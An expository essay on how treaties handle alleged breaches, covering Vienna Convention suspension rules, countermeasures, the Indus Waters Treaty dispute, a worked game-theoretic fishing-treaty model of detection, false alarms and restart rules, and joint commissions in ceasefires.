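# Suspension, Escalation and Restart Rules in International Agreements, and Whether They Deter Defection

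## What suspension, escalation and restart rules are, and what the law says when a treaty has none

A treaty is a binding agreement between states. Some treaties set out in advance what happens when one party accuses another of breaking its promises. These rules cover who decides whether the accusation is true, what the accuser may do and in what order, which obligations it may stop performing, and how those obligations come back into force. Negotiators have put such rules into peace settlements, trade agreements, sanctions resolutions, and arms control and environmental treaties, and people drafting proposed agreements on artificial intelligence now face the same choices. Many other treaties have no such rules, so the parties must rely on the limited defaults in general international law.

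### An invented agreement, from complaint to restart

Two countries, Norra and Sund, fish the same lake. Each promises to catch no more than 10,000 tonnes a year and to let the other's boats land fish at its ports duty-free. In March, Sund's officials count the crates leaving Norra's harbours, estimate a catch well above the limit, and file a complaint. The two governments have 30 days to talk. When the talks fail, a panel with one member from each side and a neutral chair has 60 days to review the landing records. It finds that Norra caught 13,000 tonnes.

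That finding is a trigger, an event or finding that allows or compels the next step. Sund may now charge duty on fish from Norra's boats. If Norra overfishes again the following year, Sund may close its ports to those boats, and after another year of overfishing it may stop observing its own catch limit. A fixed order of responses like this is an escalation ladder. Each step is a suspension, a temporary halt to some or all obligations or rights under an agreement that remains in existence. Sund suspends obligations rather than ending the agreement so that Norra stays bound by the 10,000-tonne limit. The agreement also has a restart rule, the condition and procedure by which suspended obligations or rights come back into force. Once the panel certifies that Norra has stayed within the limit for one full season, Sund has 14 days to lift its duties and reopen its ports.

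Norra may have defected, meaning that it overfished on purpose to profit from Sund's restraint. Or a faulty scale in one harbour may have recorded a catch of 9,800 tonnes as 13,000. In that case the panel has raised a false alarm, which is a finding of breach against a party that complied, and Sund is wrongly punishing Norra. Every part of the procedure affects how much Norra would gain by cheating and how much both countries would lose by a mistake.

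Suspension is different from withdrawal, in which one party leaves the agreement, and termination, which ends the agreement for everyone. As the legal scholar Laurence Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012), withdrawal from a two-party treaty also ends it, whereas one member's exit from a large treaty generally leaves it in force for the rest. A state can withdraw under an exit clause even if nobody has done wrong, and most such clauses do not require it to give reasons.

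An escape clause serves the party that wants relief from its obligations, not the party that suffered a breach. Suppose a treaty let Norra exceed its catch limit by a tenth for one year, in return for a payment to Sund, if disease killed its farmed fish. Norra could then land 11,000 tonnes without breaching the treaty. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes the trade-off negotiators face. If exit and escape are too easy, states use them whenever compliance is inconvenient. If they are too onerous, states refuse to sign, or sign and then violate the treaty when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

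A countermeasure can breach an obligation outside the agreement in dispute. For example, Sund might stop paying for the electricity that Norra sells it under a separate treaty. Non-payment would ordinarily be unlawful, but the law excuses it if it is temporary, proportionate and meant to make Norra stop its own breach. Under a snapback, earlier measures return automatically unless their opponents win a vote to stop them. Suppose the two countries had abolished some older fish duties on the understanding that a complaint would bring them back unless the panel voted to stop it. If the panel deadlocked, the duties would return.

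### The default law of treaties

If the treaty contained only the two promises, without the panel, the ladder or the restart rule, the missing rules would come mainly from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers how treaties begin, operate and end. Under Article 42, a party can suspend a treaty only as the treaty or the Convention permits.

The simplest way to suspend a treaty is by consent. Article 57 lets the parties suspend a treaty as its own provisions allow, or at any time if all of them agree after consulting one another. When a treaty has many members, Article 58 lets two or more of them suspend provisions temporarily among themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids it, they may still do so, provided that the other members keep their rights and the suspension is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. They normally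 have to notify the other members. These rules don't help Sund, because Norra is unlikely to agree to a suspension meant to punish it.

Sund has to rely on Article 60, which deals with material breach. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Overshooting the catch limit by 3,000 tonnes would probably qualify, but filing the landing records a week late would not. In a treaty between two parties, the victim of a material breach may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The treaty does not end automatically, so Sund has to make a claim and defend it.

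When a state breaches a treaty with more than two parties, Article 60 lets the other parties suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, either against the defaulting state or for everyone. A party that the breach specially affects may act alone, but it may only suspend the treaty, and only between itself and the defaulter. If a treaty is of a kind where one member's breach radically changes the position of every other member, any innocent party may suspend its own performance entirely. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since a state cannot keep its missiles for use against one violator while giving them up towards everyone else. A treaty's own rules on breach take priority over Article 60, and no state may use the article to suspend provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect the human person.

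Under Article 65, Sund must notify Norra of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency", which the Convention does not define. If Norra raises no objection, Sund may go ahead. If Norra objects, the two must seek a solution by peaceful means such as negotiation or arbitration. After twelve months without a solution, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to set up a conciliation commission. Appointing its five members can take four months, and the commission then has a year to report. Sund could therefore wait about 28 months from Norra's objection for a non-binding recommendation.

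Waiting is also risky, because under Article 45 a state that knows of the breach and behaves as though the treaty were still in good order can lose the right to invoke the breach. A state that stopped performing without notice may still give notice later, when its partner demands performance or alleges a violation, which reduces the risk of acting early.

Under Article 72, the parties need not perform the suspended obligations toward each other while the suspension lasts, but their other legal relations under the treaty continue. Both must also refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. For example, Sund may close its ports to Norra's boats, but it should not fill in the harbour they would need when the treaty resumes.

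### Countermeasures

Sund could also leave the fishing treaty in force and respond by breaking an obligation it owes Norra. The rules for doing so come from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, adopted them on 3 August 2001. The Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them that December and commended them to governments (Tams 2002).

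The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) clearly distinguishes countermeasures from suspension under Article 60. Suspension changes what the parties owe each other, while a countermeasure leaves the obligation in place and temporarily excuses the state for not performing it. A countermeasure also has a wider reach, because the obligation Sund stops performing need not resemble the one Norra broke. The Commission allowed this because the injured state may have nothing equivalent to withhold or may already have performed its side of the bargain, and because there are some wrongs that no state should copy. A response closely related to the breach is still easier to defend as necessary and proportionate.

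The conditions are fairly strict:

- Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to induce it to stop and to make reparation. The measure has to consist of non-performance "for the time being", in a form that as far as possible lets performance resume.
- Article 50 rules out force and any departure from certain basic obligations. It also protects diplomats and consulates, and any dispute settlement procedure in force between the two states.
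- Under Article 51, in the United Nations text of the Draft Articles (2001), the measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question.
- Article 52 requires a demand for compliance and an offer to negotiate. If the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides, the injured state must suspend its measures.
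- Article 53 covers termination: when the responsible state has complied, the countermeasures end and performance resumes.

States can agree to replace nearly all of these default rules. The International Law Commission intends its rules to apply only where states have not agreed on their own, and gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose members must obtain authorization before suspending obligations.

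### What the defaults leave open

Under both sets of rules, the state alleging a breach is the first to judge whether one occurred. The Commission guards against error by holding that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril", so a state that misreads the facts becomes a wrongdoer itself, even if it acted in good faith. In an arbitration between the United States and France over air services, the tribunal remarked that each state establishes its own legal situation towards others. The Commission rejects reading this as permission to act on an honest belief, and points out that France had breached the agreement. An injured state with good but incomplete evidence therefore risks acting unlawfully if it takes countermeasures. Where no tribunal has jurisdiction, the target of mistaken countermeasures may never obtain a remedy, which makes the penalty for error largely theoretical.

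The Vienna Convention sets a minimum wait of three months, and a dispute can take much longer. Sund's season may be over before the three months are up. Countermeasures can be faster because the Articles set no comparable fixed wait, but a state that acts quickly is more likely to act on a mistake.

The default rules are weakest on how to restart a treaty after a breach. The Articles give countermeasures a goal, which is that the wrongdoer stop and make reparation, but they leave open who certifies that it has done so. Article 60 states no goal for suspension, and Article 72 forbids obstructing the treaty's return without fixing the event that brings it back. Sund and Norra would have to negotiate whether one season of compliance is enough, and whether Norra must pay for the extra 3,000 tonnes or accept inspectors. They would be doing so after the breach, when they trust each other least.

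### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan have faced these gaps since April 2025. Their Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank brokered in 1960, gives India the three eastern rivers (the Sutlej, Beas and Ravi) and Pakistan the three western ones (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab). India may build certain hydroelectric plants on the western rivers before they cross the border. The treaty provides ways to settle disputes, including a neutral expert for technical questions and a court of arbitration, but it has no suspension clause. The Indian Express reports in *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* that the treaty stays in force unless the two countries modify or terminate it through a further treaty.

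On 23 April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ended its support for cross-border terrorism. That condition is a kind of restart rule, but India wrote it alone, after the attack. It includes no test or date, and India decides when Pakistan has met it. India's public grounds went well beyond the attack. The Indian Express lists sovereignty, an alleged material breach by Pakistan, terrorism, demographic and technological change, climate change and armed conflict.

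Pakistan denied any link to the attack and said that neither side could suspend the treaty alone. It also warned that it would treat any attempt to suspend its share of the water as an "act of war" (Latif, 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). The two countries fought for four days that May.

Pakistan already had a case under way against India's Kishenganga and Ratle hydroelectric projects, so a tribunal was in place to consider the abeyance. India has never taken part in the proceedings, and the tribunal first had to decide whether it could continue. In a unanimous Supplemental Award on Competence, which TRT World describes in *Arbitration court rules India can't unilaterally suspend Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*, it held that India could not suspend the proceedings unilaterally, because a compulsory procedure that one side can stop would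 lose its effectiveness. The Commission's rule that countermeasures may not interfere with dispute settlement reflects much the same concern.

The larger ruling came on 31 August 2026. According to Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive*, the tribunal noted that the word "abeyance" does not appear in the treaty and has no established meaning in treaty law. It therefore considered whether India had validly suspended or terminated the treaty, and unanimously found that India had not. Indian and Pakistani newspapers report the same result.

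Most of India's grounds look weak under the default law. India has not joined the Vienna Convention, so the articles apply to it only as far as they restate custom, but they are still the natural standard for judging its case. A material breach must be a breach of the treaty itself, and support for terrorism, even if India could prove it, does not violate rules for dividing rivers. India's complaint that Pakistan had refused to renegotiate came closer to alleging a material breach. But the tribunal found that the treaty did not require Pakistan to renegotiate, and that letters between the governments suggested it had been willing to talk. India's points about population, technology and climate resemble a plea of fundamental change of circumstances, which under Article 62 works only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms what they still have to perform. Population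 growth over the treaty's 65 years was easy to foresee.

The law of countermeasures would have suited India's purpose better, since it allows a response in an unrelated field, but it is not among the grounds that The Indian Express lists. To use it, India would have had to show that Pakistan was responsible for the attack and that India's response was proportionate, given that the river system feeds 80% of Pakistan's irrigated agriculture.

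On the same day, the tribunal ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels in the dam wall and power intake of the Ratle plant on the Chenab. The order runs until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision on the design. The Indian Express describes the neutral expert's process as discontinued since the abeyance, but the court's statement, quoted by Latif, gives July 2027 as the date of the decision. Such an order serves the same purpose as Article 72, because a finished dam wall is much harder to undo than a pause in sharing river data.

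India rejected both decisions. Its foreign ministry denied that the court had any jurisdiction over India's sovereign decisions and declared that the abeyance "remains in force". It had responded similarly in May 2026 to an award on how much water India's reservoirs may hold. India argues that the court is illegally constituted and runs parallel to the neutral expert. After the August ruling, the treaty was fully in force according to the court but in abeyance according to India. Compulsory adjudication did not settle the matter because India disputes the court's legal existence.

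### How common the clauses are

It is not unusual for a treaty to have as few rules on breach as the Indus text. The best counts come from Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, who drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty register and had separate teams code the problems they address and the clauses they contain. In her *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), 70% of the sample have withdrawal provisions and 19% have escape clauses. Only 13 agreements have neither type of clause and no limit on their duration. Her opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), reports that about half have some provision for settling disputes, ranging from encouragement of friendly negotiation to mandatory adjudication. The share is below a third for environmental agreements and about twice as high for human rights agreements.

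Provisions for punishing a breach are rarer and very uneven. The figures below come from Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*.

| Issue area | Agreements in sample | With formal punishment provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) |

Koremenos's count includes agreements whose only sanction is a right to complain to the UN Security Council, which is very different from a set of escalating steps with deadlines. "Punishment" also covers more than suspension, so the figure of one third doesn't show how many treaties have suspension clauses, let alone restart rules. A breach may also be punished even if the treaty has no punishment clause. Koremenos argues that states sometimes leave punishment out of the text on purpose, and her main example is the Nuclear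 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

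## How a response rule changes the incentive to defect

Norra and Sund both do better if they both keep to the catch limit than if they both overfish. But each does best by overfishing while the other keeps to the limit. This is a prisoners' dilemma. The table gives invented payoffs for one season, with Norra's first in each pair.

| | Sund complies | Sund defects |
|---|---|---|
| Norra complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
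| Norra defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Sund complies, Norra gets 5 by defecting and 3 by complying. If Sund defects, Norra gets 1 by defecting and 0 by complying. Norra therefore does better by defecting whatever Sund does, and the same is true for Sund. In a single season both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had complied.

Now suppose the agreement repeats every season with no fixed end, and each country values a payoff next season at 0.9 of the same payoff today. This discount factor reflects both impatience and any chance that the agreement will collapse for unrelated reasons. Getting 3 every season is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ... = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and getting 1 every season is worth 10.

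The two countries add a response rule. If either defects, both stop observing the limit for n seasons, and then both comply again. Nobody has to enforce the suspension, because a country that complied alone during those seasons would get 0 instead of 1.

Assume for now that the panel catches every breach and never makes a mistake. Norra gains 5 − 3 = 2 in the season it defects, then loses 3 − 1 = 2 in each suspended season. Compliance pays if the gain is no larger than the discounted losses:

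2 ≤ 2(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ)

With one suspended season, the right-hand side is 1.8, so Norra gains by defecting. A second suspended season raises it to 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, which makes defection a net loss. Under a one-season rule, Norra could overfish, sit out a season and overfish again, earning 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 over every two seasons, compared with 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 from steady compliance.

A long enough suspension makes mutual compliance stable only once both countries expect each other to comply, so it does not guarantee compliance. If each country expects the other to defect every season, defecting is still the best reply.

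More ambitious agreements need longer suspensions because countries gain more by cheating on them. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives a tariff example in which two countries would each charge 100% without a treaty. Two periods of punishment can support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, even permanent punishment cannot support a cut deeper than 37.19%.

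### Missed breaches and false alarms

Real panels make mistakes. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list four sources of uncertainty between military rivals: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. All four could affect a fishing treaty. Norra might falsify its landing records, Sund's officials might miscount crates, the two countries might interpret "catch" differently, or a Norran captain might ignore his government's orders.

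Suppose the panel has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a season when both countries comply, and an 80% chance of detecting a defection by one of them. Either finding triggers a two-season suspension. Let V be the value to a country of being in a compliant season, and W the value of being at the start of a suspension.

A suspended country gets 1 now and 1 next season, then returns to compliance:

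W = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81V = 1.9 + 0.81V

A complying country gets 3 now. Next season it is still in the compliant phase with probability 0.95, and in suspension with probability 0.05:

V = 3 + 0.9(0.95V + 0.05W)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives V = 3.0855 + 0.89145V, so V = 3.0855/0.10855, or about 28.4. W is about 24.9.

A country that defects once gets 5 + 0.9(0.20V + 0.80W). Compliance is at least as good if V is no smaller than that, which simplifies to:

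2 ≤ 0.9(0.80 − 0.05)(V − W)

The left-hand side is the gain from cheating. On the right, 0.80 − 0.05 is how much cheating raises a country's risk of suspension, and V − W is what the country loses if it is suspended. With a two-season suspension, V − W is about 3.50 and the right-hand side is 2.36, so the suspension still deters cheating.

The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths. The last two columns show the right-hand side of the condition, which must be at least 2.

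| Seasons suspended | V | V − W | Deterrent at 80% detection | Deterrent at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1 | 1.91 | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 28.4 | 3.50 | 2.36 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 27.8 | 4.83 | 3.26 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 5.96 | 4.02 | 2.41 |
| Permanent | 23.8 | 13.79 | 9.31 | 5.59 |

At 50% detection, three seasons of punishment are not quite enough to deter defection, and the countries need four. Better detection can therefore substitute for harsher punishment, but only up to a point, because deterrence depends on the product of the two. If nothing happens after a finding, V − W is zero and even perfect detection deters nobody. Downs and colleagues make the same point with the title of a 1961 article by Fred Iklé, "After Detection—What?"

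The penalty needed to deter a breach also depends little on how badly the breach hurts the victim. When Norra cheats, Sund's payoff falls from 3 to 0. At 50% detection, suspension has to reduce Norra's payoff by at least 2/0.405, or about 4.9, because cheating often goes undetected. Downs and colleagues argue that the punishment must at least match the offender's potential gain, and that it need not match the injury. A countermeasure that is lawful because it is commensurate with the injury may therefore be too small to deter a breach that is hard to detect.

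### When to restart

Without false alarms, V would be 30 however long the suspension, because nobody would ever trigger it. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a two-season suspension lowers V to 28.4 and a permanent one lowers it to 23.8. Under the permanent rule, the agreement lasts 20 seasons on average before a false alarm ends it. Under the two-season rule, false alarms still occur, but the countries spend only about one season in eleven under suspension. A restart rule is valuable mainly because it limits how much false alarms reduce V.

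Restarting too soon makes a breach worthwhile. At 80% detection, a country that cheats gains 2 and expects to lose only 1.29 from a one-season suspension. The best suspension is the shortest one that still deters, which here is two seasons. A longer one adds to both countries' losses each time the panel errs, without improving compliance. If the restart depends on a certificate that one country can block, the suspension may become permanent, in which case V falls towards 23.8.

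The countries could also change the trigger. If they tell the panel to find a breach only on very strong evidence, so that detection falls to 50% and false alarms to 1%, three suspended seasons are enough to deter defection and V rises to 29.5. The punishment is longer than before, but the panel hardly ever imposes it on innocent countries. If they loosen the trigger instead, so that detection rises to 90% and false alarms to 15%, two suspended seasons are still just enough, but V drops to 25.9. In a 1992 passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce explained that a wider trigger with a milder punishment is usually less efficient because it distinguishes good conduct from bad less well.

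### Suspensions that nobody deserved

The idea of a trigger followed by a fixed punishment and a restart comes from the study of cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to keep the price high by restricting output. Each firm can see the market price but not its rivals' output, and the price falls both when a rival overproduces and when demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, all the firms raise output to what they would produce without a cartel, then cut it again after a fixed time.

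In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work out that the others haven't. Price wars still happen because low demand sometimes pushes prices down. The firms join in because they know that if they ignored low prices, each would gain by secretly overproducing, and the cartel would collapse.

Green and Porter showed that a sudden price war, which economists had often read as a sign that a cartel had collapsed, could be part of how a working cartel holds together. By the same reasoning, a suspended treaty has not necessarily failed, and the suspension does not prove that anyone defected. Their best example is the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Their hypothetical industry has a price war about once a year, lasting ten weeks, and they report that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the railways. They call this presumptive evidence and admit that their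 assumptions are restrictive. For instance, the firms cannot punish a suspected cheat alone, whereas the panel in the fishing treaty can name Norra.

Riezman's *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information* applies the model to trade between countries that cannot fully observe each other's protection. In the model, neither country cheats on the low-tariff agreement, but high tariffs still return from time to time. If the trigger is changed to the terms of trade (the price of exports relative to imports), the countries do not cooperate at all. Negotiators therefore have to choose the trigger as carefully as the response.

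Noise also affects how much a treaty should demand. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that a cartel's best output is generally higher than the output that maximizes joint profit in a single period, and that it rises or stays the same as demand becomes noisier. Norra and Sund might similarly do better with a limit of 11,000 tonnes than with 10,000 if their scales are unreliable. Each has less to gain by cheating on a looser limit, so shorter suspensions can deter it.

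### When both sides would rather skip the punishment

At the start of a two-season suspension, each country's future is worth 24.9. It would be worth 28.4 if they agreed to skip the suspension and keep fishing within the limit, so Norra can propose this and Sund would gain by accepting. But if both countries expect such an agreement, Norra faces no future loss from overfishing (V − W is zero) and gains 2 by doing it.

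Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, concluded that a threat that hurts both players is not credible if they can talk after a breach. They looked for agreements in which the players would never all prefer to switch from one phase to another. In their remedy for the prisoners' dilemma, the offender complies while the other side defects, and then normal play resumes.

If detection is again perfect and Norra overfishes, it must then comply for one season while Sund does not. Norra gets 0 in that season, so its future is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 instead of 30. This loss of 3 comes a season after the gain of 2 from cheating, so when Norra decides whether to cheat, the loss is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. That is more than the gain, so one season of penance is enough to deter Norra. If Norra refused to serve the penance, it would get 1 for the season and owe the same penance next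 time, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3, less than the 27 it gets by accepting. Sund's future during the penance is worth 5 + 27 = 32, more than the 30 it would have by forgiving Norra, so Sund would refuse a request to waive the penance.

The penance also wastes much less than a two-season mutual suspension, in which each country loses 3.8, for a joint loss of 7.6. In the penance season, Norra loses 3 and Sund gains 2, for a joint loss of 1. Guzman (2003) argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that this kind of waste explains why states so often leave out monitoring and compulsory dispute settlement. Damages for breach of an ordinary contract transfer value to the victim, but sanctions between states mostly destroy it. States therefore weigh better compliance against a larger joint loss whenever someone breaches. His argument may help explain why only a third of the treaties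 in Koremenos's sample have formal punishment provisions.

In a treaty, the remedy is to make the offender bear more of the burden of restoring cooperation. Norra might have to respect the catch limit while Sund charges duty on Norra's fish, pay for the extra 3,000 tonnes, or host inspectors at its own expense before Sund reopens its ports.

This works only if the panel can identify the offender. Suppose the panel makes the same errors as before, its false alarms are equally likely to name either country, and everyone can see when a country refuses to serve the penance. One season of penance still deters defection, though narrowly, and V is about 29.8. But when the panel names an innocent country, that country loses 3 and the other gains 2.

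The theory is less settled than the example suggests. Farrell and Maskin show that renegotiation rules out many deals in other games. When two firms sell the same product and compete on price, they can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. In a variant of stone-scissors-paper, no cooperation survives. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The arithmetic for Norra and Sund does not depend on that proof. A later paper, *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, calls treating renegotiation satisfactorily a longstanding challenge.

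### How a known rule can increase defection

A government that knows the penalty in advance can choose to breach whenever it expects to gain more than it will lose. The two-season rule lowers Norra's expected payoff by 2.36, which is more than the usual gain of 2 from overfishing. Suppose fish prices jump one year and cheating yields 6 instead of 5. The gain is now 3, so Norra overfishes and comes out 0.64 ahead, while Sund loses about 5.4. Escape clauses, which Rosendorff and Milner model in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), deliberately give governments this choice. It becomes a problem when negotiators meant the penalty to prevent a breach but set it too low. Ministers who once thought of overfishing as breaking a promise may also come to think of it as paying a fee, and the payoffs here do not include that change.

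Norra can also cheat by amounts too small to set off the trigger. If it lands 10,200 tonnes, which is within the error of the scales, it gains 0.2 and raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 6%. The deterrent is 0.9 × 0.01 × 3.50, or about 0.03, and even a permanent suspension would raise that only to 0.12. Harsher penalties barely help because the panel can hardly tell the breach from compliance. The strict trigger discussed earlier protects innocent countries from false alarms, but it also lets a cheat work out how much it can safely get away with.

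Some countries may want the other side to set off the trigger. In the basic game neither country does, since suspension is worse than compliance for both. The penance rule solves the renegotiation problem by compensating the victim, but this means Sund gains about 2 whenever the panel names Norra, rightly or wrongly. Sund therefore has a reason to file weak complaints, obstruct the weighing of Norra's catch, or provoke Norra's crews into a breach. Mutual suspension creates a similar incentive if one country does better without the limit than with it. That country could withdraw, but it may prefer to have its partner take the blame.

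A known end date gives a country a reason to wait and defect in the last season. If the treaty ends after season 20, nobody can punish a breach in season 20, so both countries defect then. Since they will defect in season 20 anyway, the threat of a suspension that season gives them no reason to comply in season 19. In the basic model, the same reasoning applies to every earlier season, back to season 1. Real governments are unlikely to reason so far ahead, and they may expect an extension, but deterrence is still weakest near the end. An uncertain end date weakens deterrence much less. A one-in-ten chance that the treaty ends each season corresponds to the discount factor of 0.9, and a two-season suspension can still sustain compliance at that level.

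### What the model leaves out

The model treats each country as a single decision-maker that plans decades ahead. But governments face elections, and the fishing industry may fund one party while consumers vote for another. Suppose Norra's government expects to lose office soon and values next season at only 0.6 of this one. With the same rates of detection and false alarms, deterring that government would take a six-season suspension, which would barely be enough. Downs and Rocke argue in their book *Optimal Imperfection?* that domestic uncertainty matters less because of the mistakes it causes than because of the institutions people build knowing mistakes are possible. On that view, a lenient response rule might be a sensible precaution by governments unsure of their own future politics.

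The example also assumes that payoffs stay fixed, but power shifts over time. If Norra builds a bigger fleet, it may get 2 instead of 1 in a season without limits. Suspension then hurts it less, so deterring it takes four suspended seasons instead of two. If Norra came to earn more than 3 without limits, it would benefit from suspension. A response rule that suits the parties when they sign can therefore fail later, even if its text stays the same.

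Finally, the model assumes that a restart puts both countries back where they were, but a breach may bring gains that a suspension cannot take away, such as knowledge, territory or a finished dam. Suppose overfishing for one season lets Norra buy boats that earn it an extra 0.5 every season afterwards. Those later earnings are worth 4.5 today, so the gain from cheating rises from 2 to 6.5. At 80% detection, the suspension would have to last ten seasons to deter. If the boats earn an extra 1 per season, the gain is 11, which exceeds the deterrent of 9.3 from even a permanent suspension.

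## Establishing a breach: joint commissions and monitors in peace settlements

In the fishing example, both governments accept the panel's finding even when it is wrong. Two sides that have just stopped fighting may have no body they both trust, and one of them may retaliate within hours. Their settlement needs a way to turn an accusation into a finding both sides will accept, and rules for what happens after that finding.

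### From an incident to a finding

Suppose a government and a rebel movement have signed a ceasefire. One night, gunmen kill three soldiers at a checkpoint near a rebel camp, and the local army commander wants to shell the camp. If the ceasefire has a working process for handling incidents, he can first report the attack to a liaison office, which calls its counterpart on the rebel side and asks both sides to keep their troops where they are. The next morning, officers from both sides visit the checkpoint together, since neither side would believe the other's report. They collect cartridge cases and question villagers.

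The team then has to decide who was responsible, which is often harder than establishing what happened. The gunmen may have acted on orders from the rebel leadership, acted for a local commander who opposes the ceasefire, or belonged to another group altogether. Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, studied 50 ceasefires and found that 64% left at least one armed group outside the agreement. If the leadership gave no order, a finding that the movement defected would be a false alarm.

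If the officers disagree, they refer the case to a commission of senior figures, who may pass it to the political negotiators or a mediator. The people at each level have more authority than those below them, but they know less about the checkpoint and have more to bargain with. The negotiators may drop the complaint in return for the release of some prisoners. That may save the ceasefire, but it leaves no finding that anyone can act on later.

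The last step is the consequence. The agreement might require the movement to discipline the gunmen and move its camp back five kilometres, and let the government suspend prisoner releases until it does. If the agreement names no consequence, the army commander has a report of the breach but still no agreed response to it.

### Who investigates

The Public International Law & Policy Group, which advises parties in peace negotiations, describes the main options in its *Peace Agreement Draft Language Guide*. Some commissions include only the parties, and others add outsiders, often with one as chair to break ties. An agreement may also leave implementation to the parties and give monitoring to a separate external group. Some settlements also have a guarantor, a state or organization that promises to act if a party breaks the terms.

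| Body | What it adds | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Commission of the parties | Both armies' officers reach the site, and both sides own the result | The accused side refuses to agree to a finding |
| Outside monitor | It reports what it sees without needing either side's vote | It needs both sides' permission to move around, and it cannot make anyone act |
| Guarantor | It can impose a cost on the offender | It may be unwilling to act, or may favour one side |

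A commission made up of the parties lets the accused party veto a finding of breach. A chair with a casting vote can break the deadlock, but the side that loses the vote can stop attending.

An outside monitor avoids the veto, but its reports can also undermine a settlement. *Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace*, by Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty, gives the example of Cambodia, where a United Nations authority supervised the disarmament of the country's armed factions after the 1991 Paris accords. One faction, the Khmer Rouge, thought the inspectors were watching it unfairly closely while ignoring its opponents' fake disarmament. Eight months after signing, it refused to cooperate any further. Joshi and his co-authors warn that in such conditions a verification body can end up supplying evidence of the other side's bad faith, which may prompt a return to fighting.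 In Norra and Sund's model, better detection always strengthened deterrence because both countries accepted the findings and knew what would follow, but Cambodia's factions did not agree on what the evidence meant.

Older research strongly supports the use of guarantors. O'Driscoll's *Lessons from Peace Processes* (2017), a rapid review for the British government, cites Barbara Walter's study of negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992. Walter concluded that third-party guarantees were the most important factor in carrying out a negotiated settlement. But a guarantee is also a promise, and the guarantor must still find it worth keeping years later. PeaceRep's *How Peace Agreements Provide for Implementation* warns that there is no "magic" enforcement tool that stands above the parties and makes them honour their commitments. A United States Institute of Peace report on monitoring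 bodies, in its Peaceworks series, argues that the bodies' mandate, form and performance matter, but less than the parties' political commitment and the agreement's success in addressing the causes of the conflict.

### What the studies measure

The most favourable evidence on joint commissions comes from wars between states. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna examined 48 ceasefires since the Second World War. She used hazard analysis, which estimates how the risk of war resuming at any given moment varies with the ceasefire's features. After controlling for the decisiveness of victory, the cost of the war, the two sides' relative capabilities and other conditions, she found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. Joint commissions for settling disputes were among the measures that affected how long it lasted, along with demilitarized zones, peacekeeping and explicit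 guarantees from outsiders.

Fortna's *Peace Time* (2004) reports that states usually invest more in agreements in the hardest cases, rather than writing strong ones only when peace is likely anyway. If so, commissions are not just getting credit for easy cases, and a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would understate what the strong ones achieve. Fortna's test cannot fully measure the parties' private intentions, though, and with 48 ceasefires it is difficult to separate a commission's effect from that of any peacekeepers stationed beside it.

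Results for civil wars conflict. Joshi, Lee and Mac Ginty's 2017 study examined three safeguards in comprehensive peace accords from 1989 to 2012: transitional power-sharing, dispute resolution and verification. A dispute resolution body, such as Bosnia's Joint Military Commission, lets the parties raise a problem without breaking the whole agreement. Verification is also usually done by a joint commission that includes all the key parties. O'Driscoll reports that the study found the three safeguards together raise an accord's implementation rate by over 47%. This figure does not isolate the effect of dispute resolution, and it measures implementation rather than whether the parties stay at peace.

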